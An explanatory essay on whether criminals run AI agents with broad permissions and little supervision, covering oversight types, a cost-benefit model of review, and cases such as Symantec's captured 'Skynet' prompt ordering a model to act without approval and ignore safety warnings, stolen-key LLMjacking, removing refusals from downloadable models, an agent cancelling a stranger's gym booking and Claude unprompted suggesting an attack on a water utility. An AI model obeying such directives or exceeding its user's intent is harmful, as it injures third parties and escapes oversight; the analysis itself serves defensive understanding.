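# Criminal operators who run AI agents with broad permissions and little supervision

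## The claim, and what it means to oversee an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work towards a goal in many steps, without a person choosing each step. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and companies use them to answer customers and change bookings. Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have also published accounts of criminals using agents to look for weak points in computer networks, break in and steal passwords. An agent's operator is the person or group that sets its goal, supplies its tools and starts it. Some criminal operators seem to look at very little of what the agent does after that.

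A larger claim starts from this observation. It has five premises:

1. Criminals give their agents broader permissions than lawful operators give theirs.
2. Criminals check less of what their agents do.
3. Criminals want distance from the act, so that they can later deny having known of it or intended it.
4. Criminal deployments are therefore the first setting in which agents act with little human correction.
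5. Agents' own failures, the things no operator ordered, will therefore surface there first.

The premises above don't fully support the two steps marked "therefore". Even if criminals are as careless as the claim supposes, they would not be first if a laboratory or an office worker had left an agent alone earlier. And a failure becomes known only when somebody notices it, recognises it as the agent's own doing and reports it publicly, which criminals have little reason to do with their own mishaps.

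### What an agent is made of

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it turns it into an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, an early paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this software "scaffolding"; Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call it the harness. Developers train the model to write, among its ordinary text, requests in a fixed form, for instance to read a certain file. The harness finds these requests, carries them out and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. The model then writes its next request. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a study of AI in the criminal underground, describe agentic coding as a model and its tooling in a loop.

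The harness also holds the permissions, which define what an agent may do without asking, such as run programs, use the network or spend money. Whoever sets up the harness decides how broad they are, so the same model can be limited to reading a calendar in one product and have full access to a machine in a home-made harness. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a model may do well on every test while its harness grants credentials far too broadly.

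Criminal systems have the same parts. The security firm NorForge found more than 20 exposed control panels for a system called Cairn, and the panels were probably connected to malicious activity. PYMNTS reported in *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) that an operator gives Cairn a target and an objective, and Cairn coordinates agents that investigate the target, search for weaknesses and try to break in.

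### Four kinds of oversight

An operator can supervise an agent in at least four ways and can stop one while continuing the others, although people often describe agents as simply supervised or unsupervised.

A person can oversee an agent by approving its actions in advance, with the harness halting until the person agrees. They can also watch the agent work, either live or by reading its log soon enough to intervene. Afterwards, they can inspect the result and reverse or repair what went wrong. They may also have the power to stop the agent by closing the program, cutting its connection or withdrawing the account it runs on. An operator who never uses that power may still have it, and so may the company that hosts the model.

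Each of these measures can be in place and still provide little oversight. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and habitual consent, and that a request comes too late if the payment has already gone out. A log provides no oversight if nobody reads it. An operator can restore an old version of a file but can't take back a sent message. The ability to stop an agent is of little use while its operator is asleep.

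In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service, and captured the full instructions of a criminal agent that hunted for other people's AI models to run on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the design allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing credentials and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work," the researchers wrote. The agent clearly lacked approval steps. But the decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so the instructions show what the operators permitted, not how long any run lasted. They also don't show whether anyone regularly read the results or could shut the agent down. The Cairn panels suggest that some criminals do monitor their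 agents, since a control panel is made for a person to look at, and NorForge learned from these panels how intruders choose targets and direct their agents.

An operator who grants broad permissions and seldom checks or corrects the agent is a permissive overseer. Whether criminals are permissive more often than other people depends on how other people behave, and the evidence on that is mixed. Companies increasingly require a person to approve consequential acts such as sending money or deleting data, according to The Week's *Are rogue AI agents the next catastrophic threat* (2026). But Shi and DiFranzo write that for ordinary buyers, less step-by-step supervision "is part of the product." They reviewed 63 public research papers, manuals and similar documents about agents. Forty showed clearly how the agent reached its tools and 37 showed how its activity left a record, but only 6 showed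 where a person or a rule could step in, and only 2 showed how anyone would recover from a wrong act. Shi and DiFranzo stress that these counts cover only what developers publish, and developers may run other controls in private.

Many private users give AI agents broader permissions than any company policy would allow. OpenClaw, a personal agent with broad access to its owner's files, credentials and connected systems, became popular in early 2026. By the end of March, about half a million copies were exposed on the public internet, and employees had installed most of them without telling their IT departments, according to *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, a report by the security vendor ThreatDown. A criminal would have to give an agent very broad permissions to be noticeably more permissive than these users.

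### Who counts as a criminal operator

A criminal operator is anyone who uses an agent to commit a crime, including romance fraudsters, ransomware gangs and political hackers who want to embarrass a ministry rather than make money. The term excludes lawful users whose agents break a rule without being told to. Criminal operators differ widely in skill and resources, so there is no reason to expect them all to supervise their agents in the same way.

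The claim also leaves out most people who hijack agents, because a hijacker redirects an agent that someone else equipped and started. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, treats malicious actors who deploy their own agents as a separate problem from those who take over other people's. The criminals Symantec described belong to the first group. They took access to models from strangers, who ended up paying for the computing, but the agent was their own.

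Groups that work for governments are a borderline case. They break the laws of the countries they attack, and many of them commit ordinary crimes too. Vasquez (2025), in *Cybersecurity pros are preparing for a new adversary*, notes that Iran has used ransomware to raise funds and that Chinese state hackers often moonlight as criminals. But Vasquez stresses that state-backed hackers have far more resources and patience than typical ones. A state hacker also has a budget, orders about what to attack, and superiors who may ask what the agent did, which are reasons to check the agent's work that a lone fraudster doesn't have.

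In the best-known case, an attacker, most likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model against roughly 30 targets in 2025 "without substantial human intervention", a phrase ThreatDown quotes. The case is good evidence of what an agent can do with little direction, but weak evidence of how a fraudster supervises one.

### Ordered crimes, agent failures and agents that nobody can stop

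TechRadar also covered Symantec's finding, in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The agent's operators wrote its instructions, supplied more than 70 tools and authorised the long unattended run, so it was not rogue in the sense most readers would give the word. The operators ordered the crime, however many steps the agent took alone.

Official counts can blur the same distinction. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, and one entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), records criminals' use of agents for theft and extortion. Anyone who counted such entries to learn how often agents misbehave would include agents that were obeying their operators. Researchers on AI risk have generally separated the two. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats malicious use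 and rogue AI as separate hazards, and *How are AI agents used* (2026) distinguishes "misuse risks" from "mistake and misalignment risks", in which agents act erroneously or in unintended ways.

An agent failure is something an agent does that its operator did not order and would have stopped. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a small case involving a lawful user, who asked his agent to move him up a gym waitlist. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's. If the user would have refused had the agent asked, that is an agent failure.

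Both halves of the definition matter, as a case from early 2026 shows. An attacker with no knowledge of industrial control systems used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government bodies, including a water utility in Monterrey. ThreatDown reports that Claude, without being asked, identified a management interface for the utility's industrial equipment and recommended attacking it. The intrusion failed. Nobody had ordered the recommendation, but it was the kind of help the attacker wanted, and there is no sign that he would have stopped it, so it does not count as an agent failure. This weakens the larger claim, because an operator who objects to very little will have fewer agent failures by definition, even if the agent behaves exactly as it would for someone else. The acts that still count are those that hurt the criminal, such as destroying the data he meant to ransom.

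Researchers describe an agent that nobody can stop as a case of loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An unattended run does not meet that definition, because the operator can return and close the program. A crime that an operator ordered could lead to loss of control, though, if the operator told an agent to copy itself from machine to machine and then could no longer stop it. Warning signs are hard to read in advance. Existing studies mostly look at worrying behaviours one at a time, and *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats it as an open question which combination of them would mean that an agent was approaching loss of control.

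Only cases in which an agent fails or nobody can stop it are evidence for or against the premise that failures surface first among criminals. Reports of crimes that a criminal ordered an agent to commit can still show how broad the agent's permissions were and perhaps how little he checked its work.

### Who has made the claim, and who disputes it

No one seems to have published all five premises as a single argument. Different writers have argued for different stretches of it.

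The security industry's closest version of the claim comes from Hilt and McArdle, researchers at Trend Micro. They write that criminals now buy services from one another and assemble them by hand. They expect agents to take over that work "with minimal human oversight", and in the long run they foresee "autonomous criminal enterprises" that can operate without the people who created them. They are concerned with scale and profit, not with agents that go wrong. They also place most of this in the future. They say most criminals are still experimenting with rudimentary AI, and that fully agentic crime will be widely adopted only after a leading group proves it is profitable.

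As of September 2026, Google's threat researchers had seen agents coordinate parts of attacks under human direction but had seen no fully autonomous attack from end to end, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two months later, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) described a system that examines newly released software updates, works out which weaknesses they fix and attacks computers that still lack the update. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that the system could do this without a hacker directing each step, and that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Google's title is stronger than its finding, because its researchers still distinguished automation of particular stages from an intrusion with no human in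 any stage, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

Operators' wish to distance themselves from their agents' crimes has received less attention. One clear statement of it comes from what is apparently a reader's comment on a forum post, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*. In the comment's example, a person gives an agent a vague goal, such as increasing the bitcoin in an account, and the agent finds an illegal way to do it. The person then has a strong incentive to create plausible deniability.

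*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that loss of control requires only "one individual to unleash a capable, unsafeguarded AI agent". Its example is ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to cause harm and that achieved nothing. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum essay, argues more narrowly that a malicious actor who supplied computing power might start an agent that could not otherwise keep going. It also forecasts that a self-copying worm driven by a language model will appear outside the laboratory by July 2027. Both arguments concern people who release an agent on purpose. They make criminals a plausible source of an agent that nobody can stop, but leave open whether careless supervision by ordinary fraudsters would reveal anything.

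Hughes and colleagues are the main academic opponents of the claim. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from the criminal underground and found the use of AI there "prosaic". Skilled people used it in place of cheat sheets and to check for errors, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts. They argue that even a large jump in automation would probably not remove human labour, because improvised tools are unreliable and police and technology companies keep responding. They also distrust case studies from security vendors, who have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. That objection applies to Trend Micro, Symantec and ThreatDown. The evidence from Hughes and colleagues covers underground communities but not organised crime groups or states, and it predates the findings of the summer and autumn of 2026. A criminal with a profitable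 agent also has little reason to discuss it on a forum.

Jud Dressler, who heads the risk operations center at the cyber insurer Resilience, similarly said in CTV News' *AI isn't the biggest cybersecurity problem* that criminals' AI-aided attacks are "still kind of being run by the human".

Richard Werner, also of Trend Micro, raises the more awkward objection to the claim, because he accepts that attackers with no human in the loop now exist. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, he points out that the agent behind the intrusion he describes, at a major AI platform in the summer of 2026, came from a company's internal test of its own models, not from a criminal group.

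## Why a criminal gains little from checking an agent

Every check on an agent takes somebody's time. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how good the checker is, and how much of the damage would land on the operator. An operator who only wants to limit their own losses should review an action when

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is a harmful mistake, s is the chance that a review catches the mistake, L is the loss the operator would bear, and c is the cost of the review, including any time the agent spends waiting. The left side is the average loss that one review prevents.

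Suppose a review costs $2 and catches four in five harmful mistakes, so s is 0.8. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements of real operators.

| Action | p | L | Loss prevented by one review | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful firm's agent changes a customer's account | 1% | $5,000 | $40 | Yes |
| A criminal's agent attacks one target among many | 1% | $50 of computing | $0.40 | No |
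| The same criminal's agent takes a step that could reveal his identity | 0.1% | $100,000 | $80 | Yes |

At an error rate of 1%, review is worth its cost only if a mistake would cost the operator more than $250. The criminal in the second row is so far below that threshold that better reviewing wouldn't help him. Even a perfect check would save him only 50 cents on average. Checking would be worthwhile only if his agent went wrong at least one time in twenty. In the third row, the error rate is ten times lower, but review is still well worth its cost.

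Two things could change the second row. If another AI model could screen each action for 10 cents and catch as many mistakes, the criminal would gain from using it, although no person would be watching. He could also check the results afterwards, when one look can cover a whole night's work. That is too late to undo a mistake, but it can prevent the next one. So a criminal may drop every approval step and still read the agent's results.

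### Losses that fall on someone else

Most of the gap between $5,000 and $50 comes from who pays for the damage. If a firm's agent wipes a customer's records, the customer can sue, demand a refund or leave, so the firm bears much of the loss. If a criminal's agent does the same damage to a stranger, the criminal may pay only for the computing.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how people behave when they can't pay for the harm they cause. An injurer chooses a level of care, x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes a loss of ℓ, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ. An injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than ℓ can't lose more than y, so if he is indifferent to risk, he minimises x + p(x)y. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as he would one of $30,000, and someone with few enough assets takes no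 care at all. He also takes up risky activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. For a criminal, this would mean starting more agents as well as watching them less.

Shavell found that the problem shrinks when the law frees an injurer who has taken proper care from all liability, because he then has more to gain from taking care. A criminal operator lacks that incentive, since no amount of careful supervision makes a break-in lawful.

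A criminal may have plenty of money. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize economists for treating the injurer who can't pay and the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, as the same problem. The second describes most online criminals better. If the criminal in the second row has a 1% chance of having to repay $5,000 to the victim, his L rises by $50 to $100. A review would then prevent 80 cents of loss, which is still not enough to justify it.

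Becker (1974) reaches the same result for crime in general in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from other uses of his time. He weighs his gain against the chance of conviction and the punishment. A government would count the harm to victims when deciding how much to spend on police and prisons, but that harm reaches the offender only through punishment, if a court convicts him.

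Shavell suggests the threat of prison as one way to make people without assets take care. But that threat gives someone already committing a crime more reason to avoid being identified than to avoid hurting the victim. A criminal still has some reason to limit harm, because a disaster may bring more investigators than a quiet theft would. That reason is much weaker than the one a business has when its customers can sue.

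The formula also assumes that the operator values a small chance of a large loss at its average cost, which may be wrong for criminals. Becker observed that offenders must like risk if they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that they do. Someone who likes risk would count a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 as less than its average cost. In the example, he would skip the review only if he treated the $100,000 loss as less than $2,500, so a moderate taste for risk wouldn't change his decision. The estimates cover crimes such as burglary and car theft, committed decades before anyone could commit a crime through an AI agent.

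The same reasoning applies to people who aren't criminals. A hobbyist who could lose at most an afternoon to an agent's mistakes also has a low L, which may help to explain why so many owners of OpenClaw, the personal agent, left their copies exposed on the internet. Shavell's main example is a lawful electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A start-up with little money and an agent that serves thousands of customers is in much the same position. The formula therefore supports the premise that criminals check less than operators who would have to pay for their agents' mistakes, but not that they check less than operators in general.

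### Many targets, little time and little skill

The $50 in the example applies only if the criminal has other targets. If his agent bungles one break-in and thousands of similar targets remain, he loses only what he spent on computing. L would also have to include whatever he expected to get from the break-in if he were after a single company.

Criminals who don't use agents already limit the attention they give each victim. Max Smeets, who wrote a book on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), studied data that British police had seized from LockBit, a gang that worked through other criminals called affiliates. He explains in Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* that the criminals had many victims and wanted to get on to the next one, so they didn't search the stolen data for compromising material that might have raised the ransom.

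*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) builds the same reasoning into a model of ransom bargaining. Negotiation takes expertise, and time that the attacker could spend exploiting other victims. The paper predicts low, fixed demands in automated attacks, and negotiation only where the attacker expects a much larger ransom. One earlier study that it cites traced about $16 million from 19,750 likely victims, or roughly $800 each, which is too little to justify spending a day on each victim. By contrast, a professional negotiator reported an average payment of $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025.

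An agent makes a criminal's attention even scarcer because it takes more actions than a person can review. The criminal agent whose instructions Symantec captured could take up to 100,000 actions without approval. Reviewing all 100,000 at one minute each would take almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. At $2 per action, the review would cost $200,000.

Many operators would also be poor reviewers. The man who attacked the Mexican water utility, for instance, knew too little to judge whether Claude's advice was sound. Lack of skill lowers s and raises c, which can make even the most dangerous steps not worth checking. Suppose a beginner catches only one harmful mistake in twenty and spends $10 worth of time on each check. Checking the step that could reveal his identity would then prevent $5 of loss on average, so he would rationally let it through. He may not even recognise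 that the step is dangerous. The prediction that criminals check whatever threatens them is therefore most reliable for experienced ones.

### What a criminal still stands to lose

Arrest is the most obvious loss. Becker values a prison sentence in money as the offender's lost earnings plus the value he places on his freedom and on what he can no longer buy. The $100,000 in the example is a sum of this kind, and it would vary widely. Someone who earns well has more to lose, while someone who believes that his local police will leave him alone may put the figure close to zero and let the agent take the step without checking it.

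A criminal can also lose the proceeds if an agent damages the files it was meant to lock, because there is then nothing to sell back. With $1.13 million at stake and an error rate of 0.1%, one review would prevent about $900 of loss on average, more than ten times as much as in the identity example. Criminals make such mistakes without agents too. Meurs and colleagues examined 481 attacks on organisations from 2019 to 2023, using records from the police and from a firm that helps victims. Among the victims who paid, 2.5% never received a key to unlock their files, and another 6.7% received one that was partial, late or at first unusable.

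The agent might also lose the operator's own money. Human accomplices often steal from covert groups. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) quotes a complaint from al-Qaeda's military commander about a colleague who received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, spent 40,000 on the tickets and kept the rest. An AI agent doesn't have that motive, but one that holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet could pay the wrong person by mistake or because someone tricked it. A lawful firm might then call its bank or insurer, whereas a criminal can't easily ask anyone for help. A criminal therefore has at least as much reason as a firm to check what an agent does with his money.

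The last of these losses is specific to extortion. Victims pay only if they think they will get something in return, so a ransomware group needs a reputation for keeping its word. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) treats the exchange as a game in which the victim moves first and the attacker then decides whether to return the files. A rational victim pays when the ransom is below both the value of the files and what the victim can afford, but only if there is a working reputation system. A group that lets an agent make promises and then break them could therefore lose payments from later victims as well as the current one.

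This incentive is stronger for some promises than for others. According to Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware groups, a criminal can't take back a decryption key once the victim has it, but he can keep a copy of stolen data and demand money again (ITPro, *Ransomware gangs pretend to delete stolen data to extort victims twice*). A victim also notices a broken key at once, but may never find out that the criminal kept the data. An operator who cares about his group's reputation therefore has more reason to test the unlocking tool than to check that his agent deleted the data.

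LockBit's history fits this. The gang promised to delete the data of victims who paid and often didn't, according to Smeets' research, as reported by Computer Weekly. It also said it would ban the affiliates who had attacked a children's hospital in Toronto, but didn't. In February 2024 an international police operation seized its servers and publicised the lies. Eighty affiliates had received ransoms under the original business, while the revived one took only eight payments between December 2024 and April 2025. These figures can't give a rate of decline because the first counts criminals and the second counts payments. The police also destroyed the gang's infrastructure, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse was due to lost trust.

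Criminals can also build a reputation for refusing to bargain. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) argues that criminals with many victims should set one price and never lower it, because a discount for one weakens their position with the rest. An agent that gave discounts to anyone who pleaded would be expensive for such a group. In practice, groups have been more flexible. Meurs and colleagues also studied 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 groups and found that long message exchanges were the strongest predictor of a discount. In the full set of incidents, victims were more likely to pay after a high first demand and a large discount than after a low fixed price. How far a group would let an agent bargain alone probably depends on how much money is at stake in each conversation.

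Reputation also gives some criminals more reason to check than others. If an affiliate's agent cheats a victim, the damage to the gang's reputation mostly hurts the gang and its other affiliates. A romance fraudster who uses a new false name for every victim has no reputation to protect.

### Supervision leaves traces

A criminal who does want control has to consider the risks it might create. Political scientists have studied this problem in terrorist groups, whose leaders have to rely on operatives who may steal, disobey or kill the wrong people. Every method of keeping them in line creates messages or records that the police can find. Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), describes how groups handle this, drawing on case studies and the groups' own internal documents.

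There is good evidence that covert groups keep incriminating records. Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by participants in terrorist organisations. Fifty-seven described serious trouble between leaders and operatives, and 25 mentioned monitoring that could help the authorities. The count of 25 may be too low, since few such memoirs say much about paperwork. In November 1986 French police found a large store of documents belonging to the Basque group ETA at a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. When French police captured one of ETA's leaders the next year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

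In a review of Shapiro's *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (2013), Marone (2014) lists four conditions that determine how severe the trade-off is: how far operatives' aims differ from their leaders', how carefully the group must limit its violence, how uncertain operatives are about which attacks serve the cause, and how much pressure the government applies. The second is less of a problem for a profit-seeking criminal with an AI agent. Shapiro points out that most businesses want to maximise profit, whereas a terrorist attack can hurt the cause by being too violent or not violent enough. Someone stealing passwords in bulk is more like a business in this respect, so he has less need to control exactly whom his agent targets.

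An AI agent has no grudges or political ambitions of its own, which may also seem to remove the first condition, but differing aims are only part of the difficulty. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, shows that two people who want exactly the same thing will act differently if they have different information. In his model, the leader knows the best target and the operative doesn't, and each message the leader sends to explain it raises the chance that the government will detect the attack. An agent that knows only its written instructions resembles the operative, except that a criminal can usually give it long instructions before the crime begins. Instructions can still leak, as Symantec's decoy showed.

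The risk created by the traces is part of c. Suppose that keeping the records needed for one review adds a 0.01% chance of an identification that would cost the criminal $100,000. That adds an expected $10 to the cost of the review, raising it from $2 to $12. At an error rate of 1%, the criminal should then ignore any mistake that would cost him less than $1,500, up from $250. He should still check the step that could reveal his identity, because that review prevents $80 of loss on average. The exposed Cairn control panels show that criminals already run the risk of keeping such records.

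The trade-off between security and control may be looser than Shapiro suggests. Marone points to the Provisional IRA, which reorganised into small cells between 1976 and 1979, set up an internal security squad and became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new organisational technology, which he considers rare among terrorists. AI agents might be another such technology, because an agent that replaces an accomplice can't be arrested and questioned. But it may leave a much more complete log of what it did than an accomplice would, and the operator may not be able to delete every copy if a company hosts the model.

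The formula therefore predicts that the same criminal will check some steps more closely than others. A criminal who sends an agent through thousands of low-value targets would approve almost none of its actions, though he might look over what it collects. He would check closely before the agent spends his money or does anything that could connect him to the crime, and he would watch it while a wealthy victim decides whether to pay. It would count against the prediction if criminals patiently approved each step of a mass campaign, or if experienced ones left an agent alone with their own wallets.

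## Which safeguards a criminal operator can remove

A criminal who decides that a check does him more harm than good can drop it only if he controls it. He sets the approval steps and permissions himself in the harness, so he can remove the approval steps completely. The model's developer trained in its refusals, but he can weaken them, especially if he can download the model. The company that hosts the model monitors requests, blocks some of them and bans accounts. He has almost no power over these safeguards, but he can move to another supplier or use somebody else's account.

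### Approval steps and permissions

The harness runs on a machine that the operator owns, rents or has broken into, so he can switch off its approval steps or choose another harness. Many lawful programmers also switch off the approval steps.

Criminals don't have to build a permissive harness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several that ran on attack frameworks anyone can download. One Russian-speaking criminal pointed such a framework at a target's web applications. Its agents searched for weaknesses unsupervised and had permission to exploit them on live systems. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports a similar case from the security firm Zenity Labs, whose sensors recorded three operators taking over exposed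 AI servers between March and May. One sent a 140,000-character message that loaded an attack framework and aimed it at a French auction site, with orders not to ask for permission.

A harness can only permit an agent to attempt actions. A criminal's agent usually starts outside the victim's network and, whatever its harness allows, can do nothing there until it finds a way in. An office worker's agent may have to ask before every payment but start with access to the company's mail, files and bank account. Criminals' agents may well have more authority than lawful operators' agents, but less initial access to anything worth damaging.

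### Symantec's "Skynet" agent

In October 2026, Symantec published the fullest public record of a harness without approval steps, which its honeypot had captured. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), the operators mistook the decoy for a live model and sent it their entire working prompt, along with definitions of about 74 tools, far more than the prompt's summary listed. The tools could scan the internet for targets, break into common web software, copy databases and control a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The operators' "Skynet" mode directive, presumably named after the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films, told the model to use the tools without asking and to keep finding targets, infecting them and installing mining software.

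The decoy ran none of the tools, so nobody has shown that an agent took any of the 100,000 permitted steps. If an agent took them one at a time, at ten seconds each, the full run would last more than eleven days, and the model's real owner could cut it off at any time.

The capture also doesn't show whether the agent worked, because the decoy only imitated a model and couldn't reveal whether a real one would have obeyed. TechRadar notes that the company didn't say how many attackers or compromised victims there were. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* reports that the researchers had no evidence that anyone had used the tool in large-scale attacks. One sign that the operators had moved beyond planning is a second request, which came from a different address a day after the prompt arrived. It contained a hidden script that would have installed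 mining software, apparently on servers that manage cameras.

The size of the honeypot's traffic is also weak evidence about agents. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were searches for open AI services, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed files, all of which ordinary scripts can do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy built to tell AI agents from other attackers. In a trial of a few weeks, it collected 800,000 hacking attempts and identified six potential agents. Agents' share of attacks has probably risen since, but a count of requests can't show by how much.

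The Skynet operators granted broad permissions and were also careless with their own secrets, sending their plans without first checking that a real model was receiving them.

### Refusals trained into the model

A model's refusals come from its training, so they remain wherever the model runs. With a closed model, which runs only on the computers of its developer or the developer's partners, a criminal can't alter that training and can only change his requests. Part of the text that Symantec captured was meant to stop commercial models from refusing. Such attempts often succeed. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that Cisco Talos, a threat-intelligence team, examined real attackers' requests and found that models often complied without any sophisticated trick. Talos researcher Nick Biasini sees no easy remedy, because legitimate security researchers need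 help with the same work.

Refusals still prevent some acts. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude refused his most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. He then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The refusal probably protected those people, but the operation continued until Anthropic removed the account.

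A downloadable model gives the operator much more control. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can train the model further so that it refuses fewer requests, or use a copy that someone else has already altered. The developer can't take the weights back and has no account to close.

A criminal who suppresses a model's caution may lose some protection of his own. Refusals mostly protect other people from the operator, but the Skynet prompt also included an instruction to ignore all safety warnings, TechRadar reports. A model that has learned to leave out warnings about theft may leave out the warning that a command is about to erase the stolen files. This is conjecture, because Symantec never saw the agent at work.

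### Provider safeguards and stolen access

When a company hosts the model, everything the agent reads and every action it requests pass through that company's computers. The security company Sysdig captured another attack framework running on hijacked AI computing and found that it sent its full instructions to the model with every request. Whoever hosts the model can therefore read the plan for as long as the agent runs.

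Anthropic's case studies give an idea of how much a provider can learn. One concerns a French-speaking criminal who Anthropic suspects was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The report lists his aliases, the ten rented servers he used and the 1.8 million phone apps he searched for passwords as a total. Some of this information may have come from the authorities or other companies, since Anthropic works with both. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three Anthropic staff members, sorts by technique the attacks they had investigated over a year. Verizon used some of the results in its annual report on data breaches.

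The provider can also act on what it sees. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the ShinyHunters affiliates and added measures to detect them if they returned. It did the same to a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted roughly fifty organisations. A ban stops every agent that depends on the account, without the operator's consent and at a time he can't predict.

Criminals try to avoid this by using other people's accounts. Providers recognise a paying customer by an access key, a string of characters that programmers often leave by accident in published code or phone apps. Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for attacks that use stolen credentials to run a victim's paid AI services. Anthropic says that stolen AI credentials give a criminal something to sell, computing that someone else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

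The ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from several companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued an attack on a charity and worked on a shop for stolen payment cards. A political hacker, also French-speaking, used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European parties and media. His software switched between keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. The Russian-speaking criminal with the downloaded framework set his agents to switch to a victim's keys as soon as they obtained them. He then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure.

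Checking an agent's work is even less worthwhile when the computing is free. In the earlier example, a criminal lost $50 of computing whenever his agent failed in an attack on one of many targets. With a stolen key, he loses almost nothing, so no plausible error rate would justify a $2 review.

An operator can still lose a stolen key, and a careless agent makes that happen sooner. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled during 2026. In some of them, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst the total reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. A botnet made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the credentials. The month-long campaign and the three-week key lasted much longer, probably in part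 because they looked more like normal use. A criminal who wants to keep a stolen key has to limit how much his agent does with it, so the owner's bill restrains the agent to some extent.

Criminals now trade access to AI platforms on a large scale. KELA, a company that monitors criminal markets, counted more than 49,700 active login sessions for AI platforms on sale (*2026 AI Threat Landscape Report*, 2026). Criminals also exploit free trial credits (Kirk, *Inside the underground market for AI access*, 2026). Some underground shops sell access by volume, and Google found prices between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

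Buyers in this market can't be sure which model they are getting. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' Anthropic credentials and resold them. A criminal who bought from such a group would expose his agent's instructions to the seller, and he might blame Claude for another model's mistakes.

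### More permissive models are usually weaker

A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own machine escapes both refusals and provider safeguards. KELA reports that criminals are moving from closed models to downloadable ones such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Some groups also avoid paying for hardware by running these models on computers they have broken into. Techzine reports that one Chinese state-linked group does this to escape the monitoring of commercial services.

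Operators who use downloadable models give up capability, especially on long, difficult jobs. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* (2026) includes a test by security researchers in which models had to work out, without help, how a piece of sabotage software from 2005 functioned. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, was the only publicly available model to finish all eight stages, and the downloadable models failed. One task isn't enough to estimate how many months downloadable models lag behind, and the gap may be small on the simple, repetitive work that most mass attacks need.

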